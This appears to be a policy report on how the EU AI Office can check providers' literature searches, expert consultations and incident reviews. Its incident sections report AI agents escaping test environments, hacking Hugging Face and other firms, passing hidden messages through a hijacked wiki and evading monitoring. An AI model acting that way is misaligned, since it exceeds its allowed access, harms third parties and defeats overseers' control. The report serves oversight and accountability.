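Two mistakes by the reviewer can also make a careful provider look bad. The first is counting papers published after the provider's search. The field grows so fast that there will be some by the time the Office checks. The second is failing to match different versions of the same paper. If the provider lists five papers as preprints and the reviewer lists the journal versions under new titles, a careless comparison would find 25 matches instead of 30, and coverage would seem to drop from 75% to about 63%.

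### What AI changes for the reviewer

A regulator would once have lacked the staff time to run a separate search for every important claim in a Model Report. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes otto-SR, an AI system that screens articles and extracts their data. In tests on 32,357 records from five reviews, otto-SR kept 96.7% of the relevant articles, while the usual pair of human screeners kept 81.7%. Both rejected about 98% of the irrelevant articles. Otto-SR also reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, with more than 146,000 records, in two days.

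People still need to check the records that even a very accurate screener keeps, because most of what a broad search returns is irrelevant. Suppose a reviewer's search returns 10,000 records, of which 40 are relevant. A system with otto-SR's accuracy would keep about 39 of the 40, along with about 209 irrelevant ones. If the reviewer treated all 248 as relevant, a provider that had found 30 of the 39 would seem to have coverage of 12% instead of 77%. Somebody therefore has to read the 248, which would take a few days at most.

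Other results depend heavily on the model. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, from August 2026, covers three language models and five reviews. When screening titles and abstracts, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept 90% to 100% of the relevant studies, but Qwen 2.5 kept only 77% to 89%. In *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, Zou, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested language models on two topics in liver medicine and concluded that the models had caught up with people at screening but not at writing the review.

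The main dissent comes from *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, an October 2026 survey of published research. It concludes that language models can write search terms but can't yet run a search or screen the results reliably enough on their own. This is probably already too pessimistic, because published evaluations lag behind the technology. The August study, for example, tested models that are now several generations old. The caution still applies to finding papers, which is harder to test than screening them. Otto-SR's best-measured results are for screening records that somebody had already collected.

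The overlap method works even if the Office's AI search is incomplete, as long as its gaps are unrelated to the provider's. If both use the same model, they are likely to get similar search terms and similar judgments about what is relevant, which would inflate the overlap just as using the same database does. Providers will presumably use their own models, so the Office should use a different company's, preferably alongside a human searcher.

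A reviewer could also use a different search method from the provider's. *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases* (Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard keyword filter for finding clinical trials in PubMed, a large medical database, with a language model that judged the articles directly. A reviewer who searched without keywords would be less likely to miss the papers that the provider's keywords missed.

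### Polished reviews and invented references

Before language models, a well-organised review of 60 papers was fair evidence that somebody had spent time with the papers. Now a provider can use a language model to produce one within an hour, possibly after the Office has asked for it.

Language models also sometimes invent references, with plausible titles and the names of real researchers. The reviewer should look up every reference, because a sample can easily miss the false ones. If three of a review's 60 references are invented, a random check of ten would catch at least one only about 43% of the time. Checking all 60 is quick, since software can search for each title in the main databases and a person can check the few it doesn't find. A reference that can't be found may still be real, because blog posts move and authors rename their preprints.

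If a provider cites a paper that doesn't exist, nobody at the company opened it, and the reviewer has reason to distrust the rest of the list. The reviewer learns much less from finding that every reference is real, because an AI system with access to a database can cite 60 real papers that no employee has read, and can describe them wrongly. To catch wrong descriptions, the reviewer has to compare a few of the provider's summaries with the papers, starting with those that support the risk rating.

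Providers can use AI for the search, since Measure 3.1 does not require a human searcher. An AI system that logs its queries can leave a fuller record than a person who browses. The provider should keep a record of the model's name and version, its instructions, the queries it ran and the unedited results. PRISMA-S predates today's chatbots and has no item for them, but authors can use its item on "other methods" for tools whose workings are opaque. A polished final text or a tidy spreadsheet is not a substitute for these logs, because AI can produce both. Saved exports and search histories held in a database account are harder to fake.

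### Deciding which sources count

All these calculations depend on first judging which sources are relevant. In the study by Hamilton and colleagues, experienced reviewers applied written criteria to 185 medical articles and disagreed with the original judgements on 13. Four of these disagreements arose because the coordinator had passed on the criteria wrongly, and four more because the published criteria were incomplete or ambiguous. Criteria for AI persuasion would be much vaguer. For example, a study of political advertising without any AI might be irrelevant, or it might be the best available evidence on how hard voters are to persuade.

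Disagreements about relevance can greatly change the coverage figure. In the example with 75% coverage, the provider missed ten of the reviewer's 40 sources. If the provider persuades the reviewer that all ten were irrelevant, coverage rises to 30 out of 30, or 100%. If the reviewer instead broadens the criteria and adds 20 studies of ordinary advertising, none of which the provider had, coverage falls to 30 out of 60, or 50%. The reviewer should therefore write down the criteria for relevance before searching, apply them to both lists, and report how the result changes under a stricter and a looser reading.

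Coverage also counts every source equally, although missing ten minor studies matters very little and a provider with 95% coverage may have missed the one experiment that would have changed its rating. The list of missing sources may therefore be the most useful thing the reviewer produces. The reviewer can send the provider those papers and ask whether any of them would change its estimate, which is more productive than arguing over whether 75% is enough. Since the Code sets no numerical threshold, it is also much easier to defend a finding of breach based on a gap that affects the estimate than one based on a percentage.

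A search can have high coverage even if no one used its results. A reviewer can sometimes check whether they were used by comparing the date of the search with the dates of the risk rating drafts, or by asking which sources led to changes in the tests.

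## How can a reviewer tell whether experts were really consulted?

An outsider can look up the papers a provider cites, but can check a conversation with an expert only if somebody kept a record. Even a genuine consultation is of little use if the provider chose people who already agreed with it or asked them after fixing the release date. A reviewer therefore needs to find out whether the conversations happened and whether they could have changed the provider's conclusions.

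### What signatories have promised

Measure 3.1 lists expert and lay consultation as an optional method, but it has no rules on whom a provider should choose, what to ask them or how to record dissent. The experts may even be the provider's own staff. The Code's glossary (Samwald et al.) defines an "independent external" person as one who does not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or through its management, and who reaches conclusions free from its control. This standard applies to outside model evaluators, who must also be suitably qualified, but not to the experts consulted under Measure 3.1.

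Signatories also promise to describe in the Framework whether input from external actors, including governments, influences their release decisions, and by what process. In the Model Report, they promise to state whether such input informed the decision on that model. They must state "whether and how" only for input from independent evaluators, so a simple yes is enough for an expert panel.

The Code also calls for state-of-the-art risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on what counts as state of the art. The Office would therefore struggle to fault a provider merely for using a few interviews instead of a formal method.

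### Choices that can decide the answer in advance

The result of a consultation can depend largely on which experts are chosen. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomised trial before they knew them. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with only the internet and some with AI models as well. All three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group, not a significant difference. For the AI group, the median virologist had predicted 40% and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) 16%.

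A company could have obtained either number from a panel of well-qualified people. The groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant, so the study does not prove that forecasters beat virologists. Specialists can also err in the other direction, by underestimating AI capabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most of the 46 experts and 22 forecasters expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

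A panel from a single profession is a warning sign. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI policy, drew its 29 experts from different groups to capture different perspectives. A reviewer should ask who drew up the list of experts and whether it included any of the provider's known critics.

Experts may also have ties to the provider, such as fees, research grants, early access to models or hopes of a job. Few people know much about both virology and AI, so excluding everyone with a tie might leave nobody qualified to consult. A more realistic approach is to have experts declare their ties, include some who have none, and keep those with an interest out of the analysis. Saeri, Graham and colleagues took this last step in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where they surveyed 272 AI experts, some of whom may work for organisations with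 a stake in the subject.

The reviewer should ask which documents each expert received, how the questions were worded, and when the expert was consulted. An expert who sees only the provider's summary can hardly dispute its test results. "Do you agree that the model adds no significant risk?" encourages agreement, while "How many of 100 novices would succeed with this model's help?" requires a judgement that others can compare. An expert who hears about the tests two days before release can't improve them.

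The last choice is how to handle disagreement among the experts. An average estimate of 5% can come from eight people who all said 5%, or from seven who said 1% and one who said 33%. In the second case, a reviewer would want to read the dissenter's reasons first.

### How structured elicitation works

Structured elicitation is a family of procedures for getting numerical estimates from experts while limiting these problems. One of them, the IDEA protocol, is named after its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adapts it to AI as follows.

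1. Every expert receives the same background material, then makes a private first estimate and writes down the reasons.
2. The organisers collate the estimates and lead a discussion that concentrates on the disagreements.
3. Each expert makes a second estimate. Nobody has to change their mind or agree with the others.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

For each quantity, the experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. This reduces overconfidence. The private first estimates are the most valuable to a reviewer because they show what each expert thought before colleagues could influence them.

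The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) aims to get experts to agree on one answer. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes its steps. The facilitator trains the experts in probability with a practice problem, then asks about their vested interests, expertise and sources of evidence. Each expert privately gives a minimum, maximum, median and quartiles for the quantity being estimated. The group then discusses the individual answers and settles on one distribution. If the experts can't agree, they describe what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing them all. A provider that uses SHELF should keep the individual answers, since the agreed one can hide large differences between them.

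#### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The organiser asks "seed questions" to which the organiser knows the answers and the experts do not. Each expert then gets two scores. Calibration measures whether the expert's ranges contain the truth as often as they should. It is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly by luck. Information is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is calibration times information, divided by the total for the whole panel:

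w = (C × I) / sum of all (C × I)

The organiser can also set a cutoff, so that anyone with a calibration score below it gets no weight.

Suppose three experts give 90% ranges for ten seed questions, then estimate what share of novices could complete a laboratory procedure with a model's help. For each expert, half of the true answers to the seed questions are above the expert's middle estimates and half are below.

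| Expert | True answers outside the range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight | Estimate for novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologist | 5 of 10 | 0.014 | 2.0 | 0.028 | 3% | 60% |
| Biosecurity analyst | 1 of 10 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 73% | 10% |
| Laboratory technician | 0 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 24% | 20% |

The simple average of the three estimates is 30%. The weighted average is about 14%, because the virologist was confident and often wrong and so gets less weight. With a cutoff that excludes the virologist, the weighted average falls to about 12%. The technician's ranges contained every answer, but they were so wide that they were not very informative.

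A provider could choose whichever of the three figures suited it. A reviewer who has the table can recompute all three, and should ask whether the provider picked its method before seeing the answers.

### Do these methods beat a simple average?

Averaging several experts works better than relying on one, but the case for elaborate weighting is weaker. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 experiments. It also points out that the comparison used the method's own scoring formula and the same questions that had set the weights. Reusing those questions gave Cooke's weights an advantage.

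Williams and colleagues cite two other comparisons of Cooke's method with equal weights. Clemen found that Cooke's method gave narrower but less well-calibrated answers. Lin and Cheng found that the two performed about equally well and that both beat the single best expert. Williams and colleagues also cite Bolger and Rowe's objection that ten seed questions are too few, because detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The test in the table above could identify someone as overconfident as the virologist, but could not reliably rank the other two.

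Newer evidence on weighting is also mixed. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated eight experts with 20 seed questions and 40 new ones. Without a cutoff, Cooke's weights reduced the error on the new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. When the cutoff was set to maximise the panel's score, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and most of the gain disappeared. In real forecasts of US cases and deaths, *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) found that weighting by past performance improved or worsened human predictions depending on how missing forecasts were handled.

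Williams and colleagues tested three ways of combining expert judgements for a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. A simple average, Cooke's method and SHELF all outperformed the individual experts, and SHELF did best, though this was one session with one group. A reviewer has no good reason to mark a provider down for using a simple average, but has some reason to worry about a risk estimate that rests on one trusted adviser.

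### Panels that have estimated AI risk

Published studies show what a reviewer can reasonably expect. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran a two-hour pilot of the IDEA protocol on AI-assisted malware. Of the 20 specialists they invited, seven answered every question. The experts started from a 25% chance that a criminal group could create working malware without AI. They then estimated the chance for a group whose AI model could solve a particular hacking puzzle, for each of five puzzles of increasing difficulty. For each puzzle they had seven and a half minutes to read and answer alone, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

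The pilot's appendix lists each expert's first and second estimates without names. For the easiest puzzle, one expert lowered their estimate from 75% to 30% after the discussion. The final estimates were all between 25.5% and 30%, so a reader who saw only those would think the panel had agreed from the start.

The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed about the harder puzzles. One group thought that a model able to solve them would help criminals greatly. The other thought that tidy puzzles reveal little about the messy work of real attacks. For a model that could solve the hardest puzzles, the estimates ranged from 40% to 65%. The pilot's stated weaknesses include the small panel, the short time for deliberation, and the increasing difficulty of the puzzles, which raised some people's estimates. Experts also disagreed over whether the wording meant that the model could solve a puzzle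 once or every time. The team discarded the answers of two people who had misread the question. One of the nine named participants was also an author of the paper, and a provider should declare ties of this kind.

In a larger study from December 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For one ransomware scenario, each expert had to give up to 50 estimates in each of two rounds, and superforecasters led a discussion between the rounds. Estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than estimates of probabilities. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

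Saeri and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, surveying experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. In the later rounds, the experts saw the others' answers and reasons and could revise their ratings. Of the participants, 79% completed all three rounds. On average, they estimated a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if companies and governments added no new safeguards. The experts disagreed sharply about how likely such extremes were. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, as the paper acknowledges. A large panel does not correct for this, because the additional volunteers have the same leaning.

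Few people accept such invitations. About 20% of the 826 people whom Saeri and colleagues could track took part, as did 21% of those approached for the December study. A provider that reports a full panel with no refusals may have invited only people already friendly to it.

### The traces of a real consultation

A provider that took its experts seriously would normally have most of these records without creating them for the Office.

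| Record | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Invitations and refusals | Who chose the panel, and whether the provider approached its critics |
| Declarations of interest | Fees, grants and other ties, and whether experts declared them before they gave their views |
| Briefing documents and questions as sent | What the experts knew, and whether the wording steered them |
| Individual answers from before the discussion | The original spread of opinion, and how many people really answered |
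| Final answers and written dissents | Whether the provider's summary hides disagreement |
| Calendar entries and payments | When the conversations took place and roughly how long they lasted |
| Log of resulting changes | Which tests, estimates or safeguards the provider altered, or why it altered none |

Records are hardest to fake when someone outside the company has a copy, as the expert does of the invitation and a bank does of the payment. The log of changes is the easiest to write after the fact, so its entries should refer to dated files. A useful entry might read: "3 March: two of six experts said our quiz tests the wrong skill. 10 March: replaced it with a troubleshooting test."

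A half-hour phone call needs far less documentation than a formal panel. An email arranging the call, a page of notes and a sentence on what the provider did afterwards would be enough.

Reviewers now also have to check that the experts were real people. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a panel in which language models play every expert and the mediator, and humans only specify the problem. This can be a legitimate way to produce estimates, provided that nobody calls it expert consultation. In the December study, Murray and colleagues compared AI-simulated experts with the human panel and found that their probability estimates were close, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. A provider that used a simulated panel without disclosing it could therefore report less risk than real specialists would have.

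### Asking the experts themselves

The most direct check is to contact the people whom the provider says it consulted. They have no duty to reply, but the Office could send each of them a few questions:

1. When did the company consult you, for how long, and did it pay you?
2. Which documents or test results did you see beforehand?
3. What did the company ask, and what did you answer?
4. Did you raise any concern that you think it ignored?

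The Office has to keep the Model Report confidential, so it can't simply send an expert the relevant passage and ask whether it is fair. It can instead ask for the expert's own account and compare that with the passage. Providers could make this easier by showing each expert the summary of their views before submitting the report, and keeping the reply.

Contacting a sample of the experts is reasonably effective. If a provider consulted 12 people and misreported the views of three, the Office would have about a 75% chance of reaching at least one of those three by contacting four of the 12 at random. Most panels are small enough for the Office to contact everyone.

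The main drawback of contacting experts is that they may be less candid. Some work for governments and can't discuss what they know, and others may fear losing work from the company. If they expect a regulator to call, they may give safer and less useful advice. However, a company can keep experts anonymous to the other panellists and still name them to the regulator, as long as the experts know this when they agree to take part. The malware pilot is a good model. Nine participants, including staff of US and British government bodies, agreed to have their names published, while their individual answers appeared without names. The Office could likewise ask everyone about the process, and ask about the content of someone's advice only when the records conflict.

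Non-disclosure agreements are a harder obstacle. One of the Code's examples of a healthy risk culture is that the signatory does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if they acquired it through work for the signatory and have reason to believe it. This seems to cover paid advisers, but it is only an example, and few would want to rely on it to break a contract. The invitation should therefore state that the expert is free to talk to the AI Office.

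Under the Code, a signatory can have evaluators send details of the access and resources they received straight to the Office when it submits its Model Report. A provider could also voluntarily ask its panellists to send the Office a one-page statement of their views directly, which would protect the provider from later accusations of misquoting them.

### Consulting the people a model affects

Reviewers need a different test when a provider consults users and other people its model affects. Their stake in the outcome is the reason to ask them, whereas an expert's stake is a reason for caution. They can tell a provider what happens when a teenager relies on a chatbot for company, or when a fraudster imitates a relative's voice, but nobody should expect them to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

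Expert panels can't substitute for users and other affected people. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed rated these groups as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk. But panel members needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions, which excludes most people in those groups. And 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

Credentials matter little here, so the reviewer should ask whom the provider reached and whom it missed. A survey of current users leaves out people who stopped using the product because it harmed them, and people who never used it but were harmed by how others used it. An English-only survey leaves out many Europeans. If the provider consulted an association, the reviewer should ask how many members it has and how it learned their views.

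Even a random sample can mislead. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's users spend hours a day with it, and that one in five of these heavy users reports harm, compared with one in 100 of the rest. In a survey of 1,000 users, about ten of the 50 or so heavy users would report harm, as would about ten of the other users. The overall rate would be about 2%, although heavy users are 20 times as likely as others to report harm. Ten cases among heavy users are also too few to learn much from. A provider that wanted to understand the problem would deliberately survey more heavy users and report their answers separately.

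Signatories are only loosely committed to doing any of this. Apart from Measure 3.1, the Code gives "frequent dialogues with affected stakeholders" as an example of monitoring after release, and signatories recognise in a recital the importance of engaging lay representatives of civil society. The Office would generally find it hard to call a failure to consult these people a breach, but it would be easier for a risk such as harm to mental health, where the people affected hold much of the evidence.

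The AI Office can ask the provider for the recruitment text, the questions, the response rates and the anonymised answers, and can speak to the research firm or charity that did the interviews. It should not phone the interviewees, because someone who described a mental health crisis to a researcher did not agree to repeat it to a regulator.

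## How can a reviewer find out whether an incident review missed something?

Some of the harm that people describe in interviews is also recorded in police files, news reports and databases of AI incidents. The provider and the AI Office can both read most of these, so a review of past incidents is easier to check than an interview. But the public record is incomplete, and in 2026 several important incidents became public only weeks or months after they happened. A reviewer therefore has to find out both what a provider missed and whether it could have known about it at the time.

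### Two duties that use the same sources

Reviewing past incidents is one of the optional methods in Measure 3.1. Incidents count as evidence about a risk no matter who made the model, and even if no AI was involved. For example, a provider that wants to estimate the risk of AI-assisted fraud might start with ten years of bank records on ordinary fraud.

Commitment 9, in the text by Samwald and colleagues, requires signatories to track serious incidents, investigate their causes and report those involving their own models to the Office. To find incidents, signatories "will" review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users, and companies that build on their models, how to report incidents directly.

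A signatory's deadline for the first report runs from the day it becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. It has two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights law. The first report covers the dates, the victims, the chain of events, the model and the response. The analysis of root causes can follow up to 60 days after the signatory resolves the incident.

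The Code requires a signatory's risk estimate to take into account at least the information it has gathered under both duties, so a provider that meets all these deadlines still breaks the Code if it treats past incidents as irrelevant to its next model.

The two duties also differ in how long signatories must keep records. Signatories keep everything relevant that they gather under Commitment 9 for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. Records of a search under Measure 3.1 probably have no fixed retention period. If staff search a news archive once for both purposes, the five-year rule should cover the results, so it makes sense for a reviewer to ask for them as Commitment 9 records.

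### Comparing two lists

The reviewer can test an incident review in five steps.

1. Choose one risk and one period, and define "incident" before seeing the provider's list. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that "did or could have caused harm". A definition this broad suits the test, because signatories also have to consider near misses, which the Code defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not.
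2. Build a list from several kinds of source, such as databases, the press in several languages, notices from police and cybersecurity agencies, companies' own disclosures and researchers' posts. Note when each incident became public, and merge entries that describe the same event.
3. Get the provider's list, with a formal request if the Model Report does not contain one, and mark the differences.
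4. For each incident that the provider left out, ask for the reason and for any record of it made at the time.
5. Trace the important incidents into the provider's risk scenarios and estimates.

As with missing papers, a reviewer can question the provider's sources if it never found the incident, or its judgement if it found the incident and rejected it. If the incident became public after the provider's search, the provider isn't at fault for omitting it, but may still have to update its Model Report.

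The Office can make one comparison without any outside source. It receives each signatory's incident reports as well as its Model Reports, so it can check whether an incident that a company reported in July, and therefore knew about, appears in that company's next risk assessment.

A coverage percentage is much less useful for an incident review than for a literature search, because the lists are short. If the reviewer has eight incidents and the provider found five of them, the provider's estimated coverage is 63%, but the 95% interval runs from about 31% to 86%. The three missing incidents are worth discussing one by one.

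#### Whether a missing incident changes the estimate

Suppose a provider estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI agent breaks out of its test environment during a testing campaign, and the whole industry ran 500 campaigns last year. The expected number of incidents is then 0.5. If the provider lists none, nothing looks wrong, since the chance of seeing none is about 61%. If the reviewer finds three, the estimate looks too low, because three or more would happen only about 1.4% of the time if it were correct.

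No database records how many campaigns companies run. If they ran 5,000, the same estimate would predict five incidents, and three would be slightly reassuring. Incident databases count failures but not the opportunities to fail, so they are better at showing that something can happen than how often it does. A provider that turns incident counts into a probability should state the denominator it assumed, and the reviewer should recalculate with a few others.

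### Why public databases are a weak yardstick

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. At least three of its entries stem from the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, describes a security breach in which nobody stole customer data. A week later, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) added four more platforms and reported that data had been removed. *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), dated 19 August, is mostly about OpenAI's response, a two-week halt to development and testing.

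Anyone who counted entries would find three incidents, and anyone who read only the first entry would think the harm was milder than someone who read the second. Counting entries instead of events can also understate the provider's coverage. If a reviewer collects 12 entries that describe six events, and the provider lists five of those events, its coverage is 83%, but dividing five by 12 gives 42%.

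Incidents that nobody disclosed, or that victims never connected with AI, are a bigger problem than duplicates, which a reviewer can at least see. For example, a famous incident may have three entries while a fraud against pensioners in a small town has none. As with literature searches, the reviewer's own list will share these gaps, so a match with that list is only modest evidence that the provider's review was complete.

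A long list of incidents is not evidence that a company is dangerous. Anthropic first found three break-ins by its models, then found a fourth after widening its search. A company that never looked would have reported fewer. If the Office judged providers by the number of incidents they listed, it would penalize the ones that searched.

### The July incident and what Europe knew

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing the models, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported, and they had escaped the test environment. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into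 the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

In those first five days, public reports of the incident did not name an AI company. A provider that searched the news for "OpenAI" on 20 July would have missed it, so the provider and the reviewer should search by type of event as well as by company.

Brando Benifei, who was a rapporteur (lead legislator) for the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July break-in from a company blog post. He urged the Office to use its powers more actively, as 高 reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). But Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before the incidents became public, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. So Benifei was probably wrong about how the Office found out, though the Parliament and everyone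 else may have learned of the break-in from the blog post. The officials gave no dates, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach.

His complaint fits two later cases better. In the first, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring and used it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, although its leadership had known for weeks. The Commission then confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

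In the second case, outside researchers revealed on 11 September that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had sent no formal report. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim of attempted hacking. Euractiv adds that OpenAI did not report the wiki case either. That conflicts with the Commission's statement, which is better evidence because the Commission received the report.

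#### The follow-up from August to November

The Commission was already in talks with both companies when it sent its first formal requests in August. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman said on 11 September that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office found insufficient.

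In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The question about numbers is useful only if the Office has its own list. OpenAI's public tally already includes Hugging Face, the wiki and RubyGems, and the company disclosed further cases of unexpected model behaviour in September. If OpenAI answered "two" to a formal request, the Office could see that the answer was incomplete and fine the company for it, but it would have little to check an answer of "forty" against. The answer to the question about risk assessment is easier to verify, because the Office can compare it with the dated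 changelog of the next Model Report.

#### Does the law cover incidents during testing?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the July break-in probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the evaluation was internal and the model unreleased. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a business association, points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible was never released. According to MLex (2026), the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a closed test.

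Signatories have less room for this argument, because in Commitment 9 they promise to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development. The dispute also concerns only reporting. An incident is evidence about the risk of later models even if nobody had to report it, so a provider can't use the exemption to leave the July break-in out of its next risk assessment.

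### What later Model Reports should say

Whether a provider is at fault for an omission depends on when it could have known about what it left out. The table uses the example of an imaginary Model Report, dated 1 September 2026, on loss of control over AI agents.

| Incident | When it happened | When outsiders could learn of it | Fair to expect in the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July | Yes |
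| Claude models break into three companies | During earlier tests | 30 July | Yes |
| OpenAI agents take over a German-language wiki | Spring | Late August, with OpenAI's confirmation on 5 September | Hardly from a rival. Yes from OpenAI, if its leadership already knew. |
| OpenAI agents target RubyGems | May | 11 September | Not from a rival. From OpenAI, it depends on what its own records showed. |

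OpenAI's next Model Report after July should identify the incident, which it can do by citing the report OpenAI already sent. It should state which scenarios changed, give the estimates for loss of control and cyberattack before and after, and explain any that stayed the same. A scenario that relied on the test environment to contain the model would need a new justification. According to Küsters, OpenAI's monitoring failed to detect the agents' coordination, which was discovered about two months later through an unrelated technical problem. OpenAI should therefore have less confidence than it did in June in any estimate that assumes staff would notice such behaviour quickly.

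#### Incidents involving someone else's model

Other providers also had to consider the incident if the models involved were similar to theirs. Measure 7.6 gives incidents and near misses "involving the model or a similar model" as an example of grounds for updating a Model Report. Under Measure 1.3, such an incident is grounds for updating the Framework only if it is likely to indicate that the risks of the signatory's own models are not acceptable. A similar model is one that the signatory assumes, from public or private information, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances.

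A rival could reply that it knew nothing about OpenAI's unreleased model, or that the fault lay in OpenAI's containment and its own is better. The first reply is weak, because the rival could test GPT-5.6 Sol like any other customer. The second may be a good reason, but it is a claim about the rival's own security that the Model Report should support. Borak noted that hacking incidents had involved models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which made it harder to believe that the problem was peculiar to OpenAI.

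On balance, the providers of the most capable models had to assess the July incident, though they did not necessarily have to change their conclusions. A start-up with a much weaker model could dismiss it in a sentence. The Office could remove most of the doubt in such cases by sending every signatory a two-page account of the incident. Signatories have promised to consider such information when they identify risks, so none could then say that it had not heard of the incident or that the model involved was too different to look at.

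A reviewer can do almost nothing with a statement such as "We considered recent industry incidents and our conclusions are unchanged" in another provider's Model Report. An invented example of a more useful statement is: "We treat the July break-in at Hugging Face as evidence about our model, which scores about the same on hacking tests. We searched our test logs since January for unauthorised connections and found two, neither harmful. We raised our estimate of an escape during testing from 'very unlikely' to 'unlikely' and now isolate the most capable agents." The reviewer can ask a follow-up question about each sentence, and the Office can request the records from the log search.

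### How the Office can learn what a provider left out

Comparing lists can't reveal an incident that never became public, so the Office needs to hear about it from someone who knows. The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes makes the related point that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three channels that the Office has opened. The Office promises to keep what it receives through them confidential.

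- The whistleblower tool is for people who work with providers of AI models or systems. They are the most likely to know about near misses, or about an incident that somebody deleted from a draft report.
- The complaint tool is for any person or organisation, but it concerns AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that made the underlying model. A user harmed by the chatbot could report an incident that its provider had missed.
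- The third channel is for companies that build products on someone else's model and want to report that model's provider. They see failures among their own customers, some of which the model's provider may never hear about.

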